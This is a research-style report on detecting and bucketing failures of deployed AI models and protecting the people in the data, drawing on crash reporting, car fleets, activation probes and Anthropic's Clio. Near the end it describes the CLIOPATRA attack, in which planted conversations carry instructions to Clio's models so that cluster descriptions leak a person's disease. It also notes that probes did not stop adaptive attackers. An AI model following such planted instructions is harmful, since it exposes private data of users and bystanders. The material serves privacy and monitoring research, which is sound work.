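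Businesses usually get stricter terms. None of the main providers trains on their data by default, and some customers get zero data retention. If a deployer buys the model through a cloud company, as with OpenAI's models at Microsoft, the cloud company's contract applies instead.

A court can override any of these promises. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The order applied to ChatGPT's free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, and to developers who used OpenAI's models without zero data retention. It did not cover Enterprise or education accounts. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but a district judge upheld the order in June.

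OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the logs it had already set aside. The court later ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026. A court can therefore override a provider's promise to delete data after 30 days. A provider cannot be made to hand over data it never stored, but those data are also unavailable to anyone investigating a failure.

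### Who lacks what

Each party in the chain typically has a different part of what an investigator needs.

| Party | Usually has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Model versions, classifier results, and recent text unless the contract forbids it | The user's identity and what happened after the answer |
| Cloud company, if there is one | The text as it passes through, and samples that its abuse checks select | The ability to retrain the model, and knowledge of outcomes |
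| Deployer | User accounts, system prompts, its own transcripts and perhaps outcomes | The reasons for a change in the model, and other customers' failures |
| User | Their own conversation and first-hand knowledge of any harm | The model version, the logs, and the contract that governs them |

Suppose a clinic's chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose. The patient knows about the harm, the clinic's software supplier has the transcript, and only the model provider can find out whether the fault lies in the model. If the supplier's contract with the provider requires zero data retention, the provider learns nothing unless somebody sends it the conversation. The contract may have no procedure for that, and the patient may never have agreed to it. An engine supplier, airframe maker and airline can negotiate such a procedure among themselves, but the patient took no part in the contract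 between the supplier and the provider, so those companies have to protect the patient's interests without being asked.

### Using safety data to improve the product

A provider that collects conversations to detect failures will also want to use them to improve its models. The practical case for allowing this is that the conversation in which a model failed is often the best material for correcting it, and that a second collection system would double the storage cost and give thieves another copy to steal. A monitoring team that can't pass its examples to the people who train the model may keep counting the same failure month after month. The FTC accepted much of this reasoning in its order, which lets GM use driving data for safety investigations and product development without asking each driver.

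GM's location program is also the best evidence for the other side. GM first collected the data for internal use from a limited number of cars, but the program became a business in which a buyer's contract set the scale of collection. Once the data existed, each new use cost little. People who suspect that a safety log has other uses may opt out or stop reporting problems, and the monitoring team then doesn't see the failures they encounter. California's case adds a legal risk. Akin Gump's *California Announces Largest CCPA Penalty to Date* (2026), a law firm's analysis, advises companies to review and update their privacy disclosures before reusing existing data for AI.

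The disagreement is largely about what counts as "improvement." The FTC's exception includes developing new products and technology. Under the same wording, an AI provider could train its next general model on every conversation it holds. That is harder to defend for conversations than for braking records, because a conversation may contain a diagnosis or a confession, and models sometimes repeat text from their training data. Using one conversation to reproduce and correct the fault it revealed is much closer to what a user would expect from safety monitoring.

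A shared collection system with separate permissions therefore makes sense. The provider can label each record with its permitted purposes when it arrives, and keep those labels in every dataset its staff make from the record. Investigators could then open a conversation that the training team could not. This takes engineering work and slows some fixes, but it is still less of a burden than running two systems. Outsiders can also check these permissions, unlike a general promise to respect privacy.

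### What a contract has to settle

A contract between a provider and a deployer can leave ownership open if it settles these points:

- Where each part of the trace stays, and for how long.
- Who may open a transcript, and what must happen first, such as a classifier alert or a user's complaint.
- Which purposes the parties allow. Investigating and correcting a fault can be part of the service, training a general model should need separate consent, and the contract can rule out sale and advertising altogether. The deployer's own terms with its users have to match, because it cannot pass on permission that it never obtained.
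- How a deployer with zero data retention can release one conversation after an incident, and whether the provider may use it for anything besides the investigation.
- What the deployer receives in return. It needs the model version, the classifier results for its own traffic and notice of known faults, in a form that its tools can read and at a price that does not defeat the purpose.
- How far deletion reaches. It may or may not include backups, subcontractors' copies and test sets built from the conversation. Removing one conversation's influence from a trained model is difficult, so the contract should say whether deletion only prevents future training.
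- Who tells users if a court stops the provider from deleting their data.
- Whether new terms apply to old data. If a provider adds a purpose that needs consent, it should leave out everything that it collected earlier until the people concerned agree.

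## Collecting a little from everyone and more when needed

A provider and a deployer have less to negotiate if most failure records contain no text. Under staged collection, a company collects a minimal record of every failure and asks for more detail only when somebody needs it. The largest documented example is Windows Error Reporting, Microsoft's crash-reporting service, which began in 1999 and ran on about a billion computers ten years later.

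### A crash report in four messages

By the late 1990s, tens of millions of computers ran Windows and Office, and Microsoft's programmers could no longer work through error reports one by one. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes the service that automated the job. In the paper, an "error" is a single event in which a program goes wrong, and a "bug" is the fault in the code, which may cause many thousands of errors. The service sorts error reports into "buckets", groups of reports that probably share one cause. Ideally, each bug has one bucket to itself.

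Sorting starts on the user's computer. When a program crashes, Windows builds a label from the program's name and version, the component that failed, and the position of the running instruction within that component. Two computers that crash because of the same bug will often produce the same label, even if their owners were doing different things. In a sample of 300 million reports sorted into 25 million buckets, the instruction's position accounted for 68% of the buckets.

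The computer then exchanges up to four messages with Microsoft's servers:

1. It sends the label alone. The server logs it for the bucket's count and replies whether more data are wanted.
2. If they are, the computer asks which data to collect.
3. It uploads those data in a compressed file.
4. It confirms that the upload is complete and asks whether a fix already exists.

Over 90% of reports end after the first message because Microsoft already has enough data about the error. This reduced the load enough for one pair of database servers to record every reported error worldwide. Microsoft did not encrypt the first message, reasoning that it contained no customer data. An AI company should not copy that choice, since an eavesdropper could use even a list of failing programs and versions to decide which weaknesses to try.

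The usual upload is a minidump, a small extract of the computer's memory with a list of the software components in use. By default the service tries to collect three memory dumps per bucket every 30 days. Some bugs take far more to diagnose, and one team collected 100,000 dumps for a single bucket to work out why its program kept freezing. A programmer can also request log files or program settings, which the service then collects from the next computers that report the same label.

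Under Windows XP, Microsoft could ask a computer to save more data the next time it crashed, but the computer might never crash in the same way again. Windows Vista therefore saved the full contents of the operating system's memory after a system crash, sent Microsoft a short extract, and sent the rest only on request.

On the server, about 500 rules sort the uploaded reports again. The most important ones score each function that was in progress when the program crashed from 0 to 5 by how likely it is to be the cause. A function that only copies memory scores 0. Some rules split a bucket that probably contains two bugs, and others merge buckets that probably contain the same one.

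Windows sent nothing without the consent of the user or an administrator, and the default answer was no. It replaced serial numbers and other known identifiers with zeros. It could not reliably find personal details in a memory dump, so Microsoft collected as little of that memory as possible and allowed staff to use the data only for debugging and improving programs. A business could send its employees' reports to its own server and pass on only some to Microsoft, much as a deployer might keep its own transcripts.

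Microsoft lost some error reports because it required users' consent. Glerum and colleagues estimated from measurements on more than 100,000 computers that Windows XP users submitted 40–50% of errors. On Vista the figure rose to 70–80%, even though Vista reported more kinds of error. Vista let people agree once to all future reports, which almost doubled the opt-in rate. A single consent is easier to defend here than in General Motors' case because it covered one purpose. At least a fifth of errors still never reached Microsoft, and they may have differed from those that did.

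### What Microsoft found in the reports

A large collection of error reports can reveal causes that no single report would. In one case, many crashes seemed to come from a part of Windows that Microsoft's programmers had good reason to trust, so they looked for something else the failing computers had in common. They found that 96% were running a particular driver, a program that operates a device, made by another company. A far smaller share of the computers in other error reports had it. Microsoft contacted the driver's maker, which found the bug in its code.

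Counting reports also helped programmers decide what to fix first. In early tests of Office 2010, a quarter of all reports fell into well under 1% of the buckets, so a team that started with the fullest buckets could help many users quickly. Across seven Microsoft products, programmers were 4.5 to 5.1 times more likely to fix a bug from Windows Error Reporting than one a person had reported. Glerum and colleagues attribute this to the content of the reports, because a memory dump records the program's internal state while a person can describe only the symptoms. But the comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because programmers could also see how many errors each automatically reported bug caused, and they may have dismissed some human reports as misunderstandings or matters of taste.

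The Renos malware showed how fast the system could register a new problem. In February 2007, Renos made the program that draws the Windows desktop crash and restart repeatedly. Owners could not use their infected computers, but the machines could still send error reports and receive updates. Reports rose from zero to almost 1.2 million a day. On 27 February, Microsoft released an update that recognised the malware, and within three days reports had fallen below 100,000 a day. There were far fewer infected computers than reports, since one computer sent 27,000. A company that counts only reports can therefore mistake a few badly affected users for a widespread fault.

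All these figures come from the team that built the service. The driver and Renos cases are the strongest evidence because, in each, the fault was found or crashes fell sharply after Microsoft acted on the data.

### Asking a fleet of cars for one kind of scene

Useful data is harder to collect from cars. A car's cameras record continuously, but most of the footage shows ordinary driving. The scenes that its software handles poorly rarely cause a crash, so the maker needs another way to find them.

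Karpathy (2025), in *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, a European patent held by Tesla, describes one method. Suppose the driving software has trouble recognising tunnel exits. Engineers gather perhaps a hundred or a thousand pictures, some with tunnel exits and some without, and run them through the neural network that already interprets the car's camera images. They use the numbers from one of the network's inner layers to train a much smaller program, a trigger classifier, to recognise tunnel exits. Tesla can send this classifier to cars wirelessly without changing the driving software.

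As the car drives, the classifier scores each scene. If the score passes a threshold, the car uploads the images with details such as its speed and location. Engineers can add conditions, such as collecting at most one scene every 30 minutes or collecting only at dawn and dusk. Staff discard the false matches, label the rest and use them to train a better driving network.

A classifier trained on so few examples will miss some scenes. If several cars report an obstacle at the same place, the server can request images from nearby cars even when their classifiers give low scores. This produces examples from angles the classifier does not recognise.

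A patent describes what a company might do, so it is weak evidence of what Tesla does, but secondary accounts suggest that Tesla has used something similar. The newsletter Dynamically Typed reported that Tesla's fleet was running 221 hand-written triggers in 2021. According to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, a request for partly hidden stop signs produced tens of thousands of new images.

BMW uses a simpler method. Since April 2026, some of its cars have uploaded video when a defined event occurs, such as an emergency-braking warning or an obstacle in the road. According to BMW's *Data protection notice on the collection of video data*, each clip lasts at most 120 seconds, and the car overwrites everything else. The driver must consent first, and the car obscures faces and number plates as far as it can before uploading. Volkswagen Group similarly uses emergency braking and sudden swerves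 as triggers. Such events are easy to define, but they only reveal situations in which the car or driver reacted. Tesla's classifiers can also search for scenes in which nobody noticed a problem, if an engineer has thought to request them.

### Four stages for a hosted model

Windows starts its reporting process automatically after a crash, but a wrong answer from an AI model usually triggers no report, so the first check has to run on every conversation. Because the text is already on the server, the later stages control what the company keeps and who reads it. For Windows and cars, these stages also control what leaves the customer's device.

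**A provider can check all traffic with little extra compute.** Counting tool errors and retries takes almost none. To judge content, a provider can use an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a model produces internally while it processes text. The probe needs little compute because the model has already calculated those numbers. It is essentially the same technique as Tesla's trigger classifier, and Karpathy's patent cites the 2016 paper that introduced linear probes, the simplest kind.

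Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as a language model asked to judge the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They then combined the two, letting the probe decide when its score was very high or very low and sending uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Consulting Flash on 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than either one alone, though the margins of error were wide. The work informed probes that Google now uses in Gemini. However, the methods did not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the probe, and probes trained only on short prompts worked poorly on long ones.

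Running many checks at once need not slow a model much. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 small classifiers together on a model server, which kept 97–98% of its usual throughput. The classifiers averaged about 80% accuracy across 24 tasks. That would be far too low for punishing users, but classifiers this accurate could still help decide which traces to examine more closely.

The provider or deployer also stores a random sample of conversations, whatever their scores. Windows Error Reporting had less need for this because crashes are easy to recognise. An AI company needs the sample to find failures that its checks miss and to learn what normal use looks like.

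**Full traces for chosen cases.** When a conversation triggers an alert or a complaint, the company keeps its complete trace. It can limit the number of traces kept for each bucket, as Microsoft did with memory dumps, and raise the limit when an investigator asks. Since a model may not repeat its output, it is also worth copying Vista's solution, with the deployer briefly holding every full trace in its own storage and sending the provider only the few that an investigation needs. Under zero data retention, this may be the only way to recover the evidence.

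People review data last, and see only what the earlier stages could not resolve. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the stages for the company's internal agents as activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. Microsoft staff who review flagged conversations need a manager's approval for access, and they do not review those of customers with an approved exemption.

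Other providers screen traffic similarly. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running AI models, summarises disclosures from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and finds that each first uses a screen that needs little compute, then a stronger one on whatever the first flags.

Reading everything closely would be very expensive, even with AI doing the reading. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent about $400,000 on AI services to investigate one hacking incident. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, so each cost roughly $300 to investigate. A company can justify that for a serious incident but not for a routine check.

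### Bucketing without a faulty line of code

Sorting AI failures into buckets is harder because they have no equivalent of the crashing instruction, which Windows labels mainly relied on. A model runs essentially the same calculations whether it answers correctly or not, so an engineer can record every calculation and still find no line of code to correct.

In Microsoft's Office 2010 tests, up to 37% of PowerPoint reports may have been in the wrong bucket, mainly because reports of one bug were spread over several buckets. Microsoft could tolerate this because the biggest buckets still pointed to real bugs, and when a bucket mixed reports of two bugs, the second became visible after programmers fixed the first.

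An AI model can also give different outputs for the same input, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. The same weakness may cause a failure in one run but not the next, or cause two failures that share hardly any words. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) addresses this in agents by using a language model to merge steps that mean the same thing before comparing successful and failed tasks.

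Failing to reproduce a fault once is weak evidence that it is gone. If a prompt triggers the fault in one run out of 20, a single rerun will miss it 95% of the time. An investigator needs about 60 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it again.

Grouping conversations by subject often produces the wrong groups, even though language models do it well. Suppose a medical chatbot gives two wrong doses, one because it relied on an outdated leaflet and the other because it multiplied incorrectly. An accounting assistant built on the same model then makes the same kind of multiplication error in an invoice. Sorting by subject would put the two doses together, although the second dose and the invoice probably need the same fix. *ProbeLLM* (2026) argues that groups should reflect how a model fails and not just what the input is about.

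Some failures belong in more than one bucket. The coding agent that deleted the wrong files was missing an instruction and also had permissions that were too broad. *ProbeAgent* (2026) uses a language model to describe each group of failures, then checks each description against similar failures outside the group. A new failure can match several descriptions or none. This departs from Microsoft's ideal of one bug per bucket, but it describes agent failures better. The bucket totals may then add up to more than the number of failures.

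The visible error may also come long after its cause. In an example from *Agent System Operations* (2026), one agent changes a data format, which makes a second agent's tool call fail and then a third agent's check. Grouping this under "tool failure" would send engineers to the second agent instead of the first. Language models also mistake the step where a problem appears for its cause. *AgentTrace* (2026) tested one on finding the original cause in records of agents at work, and 47.4% of the model's 173 errors were of this kind.

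The most practical approach is to sort twice, as Microsoft does. Software can assign a first label from the tool, error code, model and prompt versions, and any alert category, all of which it records exactly. This label will be crude, but it takes little compute and need not contain any of the user's text. A language model can then analyze a limited number of full traces from each group and split or merge the groups by cause. Anthropic's Clio already groups ordinary conversations automatically.

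Microsoft's method of finding the faulty driver carries over to deployed models almost unchanged, because it doesn't require anyone to understand how the failure happens. If 80% of failed tasks used prompt version 52 but only 30% of all tasks did, that version is worth investigating. It may still not be the cause, for example if the customers who received it first also had the hardest tasks. The 30% has to come from a record of ordinary use, such as the random sample.

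### How many random records are enough

Suppose a kind of failure occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations. The chance that a random conversation lacks it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent conversations all lack it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For at least a 95% chance of seeing the failure once or more, (1 − *p*)ⁿ must be no more than 0.05. So *n* must be at least about 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

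| Frequency of the failure | Random conversations needed | Days at 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Less than 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 300 |

If a service handles a million conversations a day, sampling 10,000 of them is a 1% sample. A failure that affects one conversation in 100,000 happens about ten times a day. By the time the company can be 95% sure of having sampled at least one case, the failure will have happened about 300 times.

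By the same rule, if reviewers examine 300,000 random conversations and find no cases of a failure, they can say with 95% confidence that it affects no more than about one conversation in 100,000, though they can't rule it out.

These numbers hold only if the reviewer recognises every case. If an AI reviewer catches only half, the sample must be twice as large. The conversations must also be independent, and they aren't if one person produces hundreds of similar ones, like the computer that produced 27,000 crash reports. Sampling users first, and then a few conversations from each, reduces that problem, but the company must then adjust for how much each person uses the service.

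It also takes far more conversations to measure how common a failure is than to see it once. An estimate accurate to within about 20% needs roughly 100 cases. If the failure occurs in one in 100,000 conversations, that means sampling about ten million conversations at random.

### Finding cases and measuring rates

Triggered sampling keeps conversations that show signs of trouble, so reviewers can find the same failures with far less reading. Suppose a trigger selects 1% of all conversations and catches 80% of the cases of a failure that affects one conversation in 100,000. The failure then appears in one in 1,250 of the selected conversations, which is 80 times the overall rate. Reviewers would need to read about 3,750 selected conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a case, compared with about 300,000 random ones.

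Real triggers are often weaker. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used AI judges to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, in these conversations. The judges then worked out what had gone wrong and grouped the results. In one conversation, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted whole rows. The mistake became clear only when the user complained that the data had gone. This method has an advantage over a classifier built for a known problem because nobody has to specify the failure in advance. Like ratings, though, the method misses mistakes that users don't notice.

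The failure rate in a triggered sample differs from the rate in the whole service. Suppose that 100,000 of a million conversations show a worsening mood, and that 2% of these contain a violation, compared with 1% of the other 900,000. There are then 2,000 plus 9,000, or 11,000, violations in total, which is 1.1% of all conversations. If reviewers read 4,000 conversations from the first group and 1,000 from the second, they would expect to find 80 violations in the first and 10 in the second, or 1.8% of what they read.

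Weighting each conversation by the number it represents corrects the figure. Each one from the first group represents 25 conversations (100,000 divided by 4,000), and each one from the second represents 900. Multiplying 80 by 25 and 10 by 900 gives a total of 11,000 again. But 9,000 of that total comes from only 10 cases. If the sample had happened to include 6 or 14 instead, the estimate would have been 7,400 or 14,600. A team that wants a reliable rate should therefore read more of the untriggered conversations, even though each is less likely to contain a failure.

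If the team keeps no untriggered conversations, weighting can't make up for the missing data. In this example, the team would have no information about 9,000 of the 11,000 violations. This is the strongest reason to keep a random sample, even though most of it will show the model working properly.

Limits on collection cause a similar distortion. If a deployer keeps three traces per bucket each month, a fault with 50,000 cases and a fault with three will look equally common in its archive. Microsoft avoided this by counting every label it received, whether or not it collected a memory dump. An AI company can likewise count every failure that its lightweight check detects. For the rest, it should store each trace with the reason for keeping it, the version of the trigger and the probability that the system would select it. Analysts need that probability to calculate sampling weights later.

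## Protecting the people in the data

The random sample a company needs to measure failure rates consists mostly of conversations in which nothing went wrong. Users may have mentioned an illness, a divorce or a colleague in them, and they gain nothing directly when the company keeps the text. Makers of connected products have faced this problem longer than AI companies. Some of their worst privacy failures involved data they had good engineering reasons to collect.

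### How connected products exposed their users

Tesla has employed hundreds of people to label objects in recordings from customers' cars, so that its driving software can learn to recognise them. Between 2019 and 2022, groups of employees shared some of these recordings on an internal messaging system, as Stecklow, Cunningham and Jin reported in *Tesla workers shared sensitive images recorded by customer cars* (2023). One showed a naked man approaching a car, and another a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle. Staff also saw inside customers' garages, partly because Autopilot had trouble backing out of them and labellers had to study the footage. Tesla told customers that the recordings were anonymous, but seven former employees said their software could show where a recording was made.

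Reuters reporters contacted more than 300 former employees and spoke to nine who described the sharing. They obtained none of the images and could not establish how common the practice was. Some former employees had only seen colleagues share recordings for work.

Labellers had to see the images to do their jobs, so restricting access to people who needed it would not have prevented this. Tesla could have made the images harder to copy into a chat and hidden the map of where the car was, which a person outlining traffic lights rarely needs. Managers sometimes objected to images in open channels, but staff kept sharing them in private ones. US Senators Markey and Blumenthal later asked Tesla why its policies and technical measures had failed.

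Volkswagen Group's software subsidiary, Cariad, stored movement data from about 800,000 electric cars where outsiders could have reached it without much difficulty, according to Heise's *Stored in the cloud*. *Der Spiegel* investigated the exposure with the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. In their talk for the club, *Wir wissen, wo dein Auto steht* ("We know where your car is"), Flüpke and Kreil traced the exposure to a diagnostic function that somebody had forgotten to switch off. The function gave out a copy of a running program's memory, which contained login credentials. Such copies, called memory dumps, helped Microsoft diagnose crashes, but they can also contain any secrets the program is using at the time.

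The data gave the positions of 468,721 cars to within about 10 centimetres and of another 338,636 to within about 10 kilometres. Flüpke and Kreil concluded that Volkswagen had forgotten to shorten the coordinates in the larger group. The precise coordinates revealed where drivers lived, where they took their children to school, and which of them worked for an intelligence service or visited a brothel.

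The Drive reported that Cariad said it used pseudonymised data on charging habits to improve batteries and software, and did not combine it with other data in a way that would identify anyone. Pseudonymised data has codes in place of names. But the exposed records also linked vehicles to user numbers, and more than 600,000 user numbers to names and email addresses. Even without those links, the address where a car spends every night can identify a household. Engineers studying batteries may want to know the local climate, but a location accurate to 10 kilometres is precise enough for that. The company said that customers did not need to do anything, according to blue News' *Data from 800,000 VW cars were unprotected on the internet* (2024).

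Data can also be intercepted on the way to the server. In December 2013, *Der Spiegel* reported, based on leaked documents, that the US National Security Agency had been picking Windows crash reports out of internet traffic. The magazine thought the method had little practical importance. Still, Microsoft had put its users at risk by leaving the first message of each report unencrypted. An AI agent's error codes and list of tools need encryption too.

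### People who agreed to nothing

Tesla asked owners for permission before collecting data from their cars, and General Motors at least had drivers click "accept", but neither company could ask the people outside the car. The Dutch Data Protection Authority investigated Tesla's Sentry Mode, which records suspicious activity around a parked car. Stecklow and colleagues report that the authority found the cars had filmed passers-by without their knowledge, and that an owner who parked in front of a window could watch the people inside. The authority held the owners legally responsible rather than Tesla. It did not fine Tesla, which had changed the feature, for example by making the headlights pulse to warn people nearby.

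AI agents create the same problem with text. If a user asks an agent to sort their inbox, the agent reads messages from people who may never have used an AI product, and those messages mention others. None of these people has a contract with the provider or a privacy setting they can change, and they probably won't learn that a trace contains their words.

Counting users doesn't protect these bystanders very well. Suppose 60 parents each ask a chatbot how to complain about the same teacher. A rule that hides any group with fewer than 50 users would not hide this group, even though all the requests concern one person. To protect the teacher, the company has to remove identifying details from the text.

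It can also keep less of the text. BMW's cars obscure faces and number plates before uploading video. Similarly, an agent's trace could record which email the agent opened, and a digital fingerprint to show whether the email has changed since, but leave the email itself in the user's mailbox. An investigator who needs the email would ask the user for it, but the user may have deleted it by then.

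### How Clio works

Removing identities by hand is impractical for millions of conversations, and it would require staff to read them. Anthropic's Clio has AI models do the reading instead. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it turns conversations into short descriptions of what people use Claude for:

1. **Facets.** A small model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user asked for. Each answer is called a facet. The model has instructions to write no more than two sentences and to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
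2. **Clusters.** Another program converts each answer into 768 numbers, chosen so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then groups the answers that are closest together.
3. **Thresholds.** Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts. This minimum is an aggregation threshold, the number of people or records a group must contain before analysts may see it.
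4. **Summaries.** A larger model reads a sample of answers from the cluster, along with 50 similar answers from outside it for contrast. It writes a title and a two-sentence description, again with instructions to omit private information.
5. **Audit.** A model scores each description from 1, which means it identifies a person, to 5, which means it identifies nobody. Clio removes any cluster whose description contains private information.

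Clio then arranges the remaining clusters under broader headings. In one example from WildChat, a public collection of chats, a user wanted a caption for a clip about why local businesses should use video marketing. In the facet, this became "digital marketing." Clio put the conversation in a cluster about writing social media captions, and put that cluster under a heading about marketing strategy. Removing detail at each step protects the user, but an engineer would need that detail to find out why an answer was wrong.

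Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations with this method cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, including $45 for extracting facets. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day could process them all for only about $490 a day.

To test Clio's accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages, with known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right one of 20 topics, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, which matter most to a safety team. The team attributed the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also made the artificial chats worse, and partly to overlapping categories.

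The team had a model score 5,000 real conversations for privacy at each stage. About 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation, compared with about 1.5% of the facets and none of the cluster descriptions. The scoring model had judged 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly. But the team had made the examples meant to fail by inserting invented private details into harmless descriptions, so the test did not measure how the model would perform against attempts to deceive it.

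Clio's best result in practice was exposing a spam network. It found a large cluster of requests, from many accounts, for search-engine keywords about the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff looked into the accounts, found that they were working together, and removed them. This is good evidence that grouping conversations by meaning is useful. The case doesn't test Clio's privacy protections, because Anthropic switches off the thresholds and the audit when it uses Clio for safety work, and can link the results to accounts.

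### An attack that gets past the layers

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that none of Clio's layers is perfect, and rely on one layer to catch what another misses. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests whether an attacker could defeat several layers at once. The attacker wants to learn which disease a particular person has discussed with a chatbot. They know the person's age, gender and one symptom, as well as which models the system uses and its minimum cluster size. They can also open accounts, send their own conversations, and read the published cluster descriptions.

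The attacker plants conversations similar enough to the target's to be grouped into the same cluster, and adds instructions for the models that process them. If the attack works, the published description reveals the disease. The planted conversations also count toward the threshold that should protect the target, which helps the cluster meet it.

Annamalai and colleagues ran the attack on a local copy of Clio, using 100 artificial medical chats mixed with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. Some of the artificial chats were about the user's father, friend or young daughter, so a successful attack on a real chat of this kind would expose someone other than the user. When Clio ran on Qwen models, the attack extracted the disease from up to 65% of the chats, and about 98% of those answers were correct. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had designed Clio's instructions, it extracted the disease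 from 17% of chats and was right every time.

The attack also became less effective as the dataset grew. In tests with Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it succeeded on 26% of chats in a dataset of 1,000, 8% in one of 10,000 and 2% in one of 100,000. Even 2% is too many for a system that promises privacy to every user. Across four families of models, the audit step flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease, and gave more than half of them the top privacy score.

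Annamalai and colleagues told Anthropic about the weakness. By their account, the company questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the general risk. It said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter limits on access to Clio.

### Anthropic's researcher pilot and privacy audit

Anthropic has since given outsiders more access to Clio's results. In August 2026, after renaming the tool Anthropic Insights, the company published the results of a pilot with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), each team designed its own study of roughly 250,000 conversations and received only cluster descriptions and counts. The teams could publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic reviewed every description before releasing it and removed or altered less than 5% in each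 study, mainly descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards.

Privacy made the studies harder to check because the researchers could not open a conversation to see whether Claude had understood their question. The categories also depend on how the question is worded. The researchers tried their questions on WildChat first, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to find a fault in every conversation, it will find one. It may also exaggerate a minor fault, for example by calling ordinary agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories to measure how common a problem is, and Clio's open-ended clusters to understand what each category contains.

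Before publication, Anthropic also gave the cluster descriptions to privacy specialists at Imperial College London and asked them to try to identify users. They had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic did not consider this a privacy breach, but it plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially and to run the specialists' method on future releases itself.

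Annamalai and colleagues do not think the audit rules out their attack. Anthropic had judged planted conversations impractical because an attacker would not know the sampling period or the researcher's question in advance, and the conversations would have to survive random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or somebody the researcher knows, could learn a study's design beforehand and plant conversations to suit it. They add that malicious users reportedly already send huge numbers of conversations.

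Sampling is the stronger part of Anthropic's case. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, the attacker would need to send about 49,000 planted conversations to get about 49 into the sample. The target's conversation would still have only a one in 1,000 chance of being sampled, and the attacker can't improve those odds. An attack on a chosen person is therefore unlikely to work against a small sample of a large service.

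But then the sampling provides most of the protection, and the auditing model hardly any. Clio can select conversations by subject, so a provider could study every conversation about one rare disease, and the protection would largely disappear. A company that copies the method should keep the sampling rate low and have outsiders test the method with planted conversations, which the Imperial team's brief treated as out of reach.

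### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from published results, even if they already know a great deal. It requires the results to be partly random. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except for one person's data. A method *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

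If ε is small, any result is almost as likely without the person's data as with it, so the result reveals little about them. The second number, δ, is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails.

Randomised response is the simplest example. Suppose a company asks 10,000 users whether a chatbot's advice has harmed them. Each user secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Nobody can be sure from a single "yes" whether that user was harmed, because some users say "yes" by chance. A user who was harmed says "yes" with probability 3/4, and one who was not says "yes" with probability 1/4. A "yes" is therefore three times as likely from a harmed user, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1, and δ is zero.

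The company can still estimate the overall rate. If a fraction *p* of users were harmed, the expected share of "yes" answers is *p*/2 + 1/4, so the company subtracts 1/4 from the share it observes and doubles the result. With a true rate of 1%, it should see 25.5% "yes". The standard error of that share is √(0.255 × 0.745 / 10,000), or about 0.44 percentage points, so the standard error of the estimated rate is twice that, about 0.9 points.

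An estimate of 1% with an error of 0.9 points is barely distinguishable from zero. If everyone had told the truth, the error would have been about 0.1 points. The company would need about 77 times as many users to get that precision with the coin flips.

A company that already holds the true answers can get a much more accurate result by counting them and adding random noise to the total. With the same ε, the standard method typically changes the count by about one person, while the coin flips typically change the estimate by 87. However, adding noise to the total requires users to trust the company with their real answers. The provider of a hosted model has usually received the text already, so this method is more practical there. Randomised response is better suited to models that run on people's own devices.

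URANIA, which Annamalai and colleagues also attacked, applies differential privacy to a system like Clio. It adds noise when it selects the keywords for a cluster's description, so a disease may appear in the description even if nobody in the cluster mentioned it. An attacker who sees a disease there can no longer be sure that it belongs to the target. On the unprotected system, all of the attack's confident answers were correct. With ε set to 25, between 15% and 51% were correct, depending on the models. With ε set to 50, between 58% and 100% were correct.

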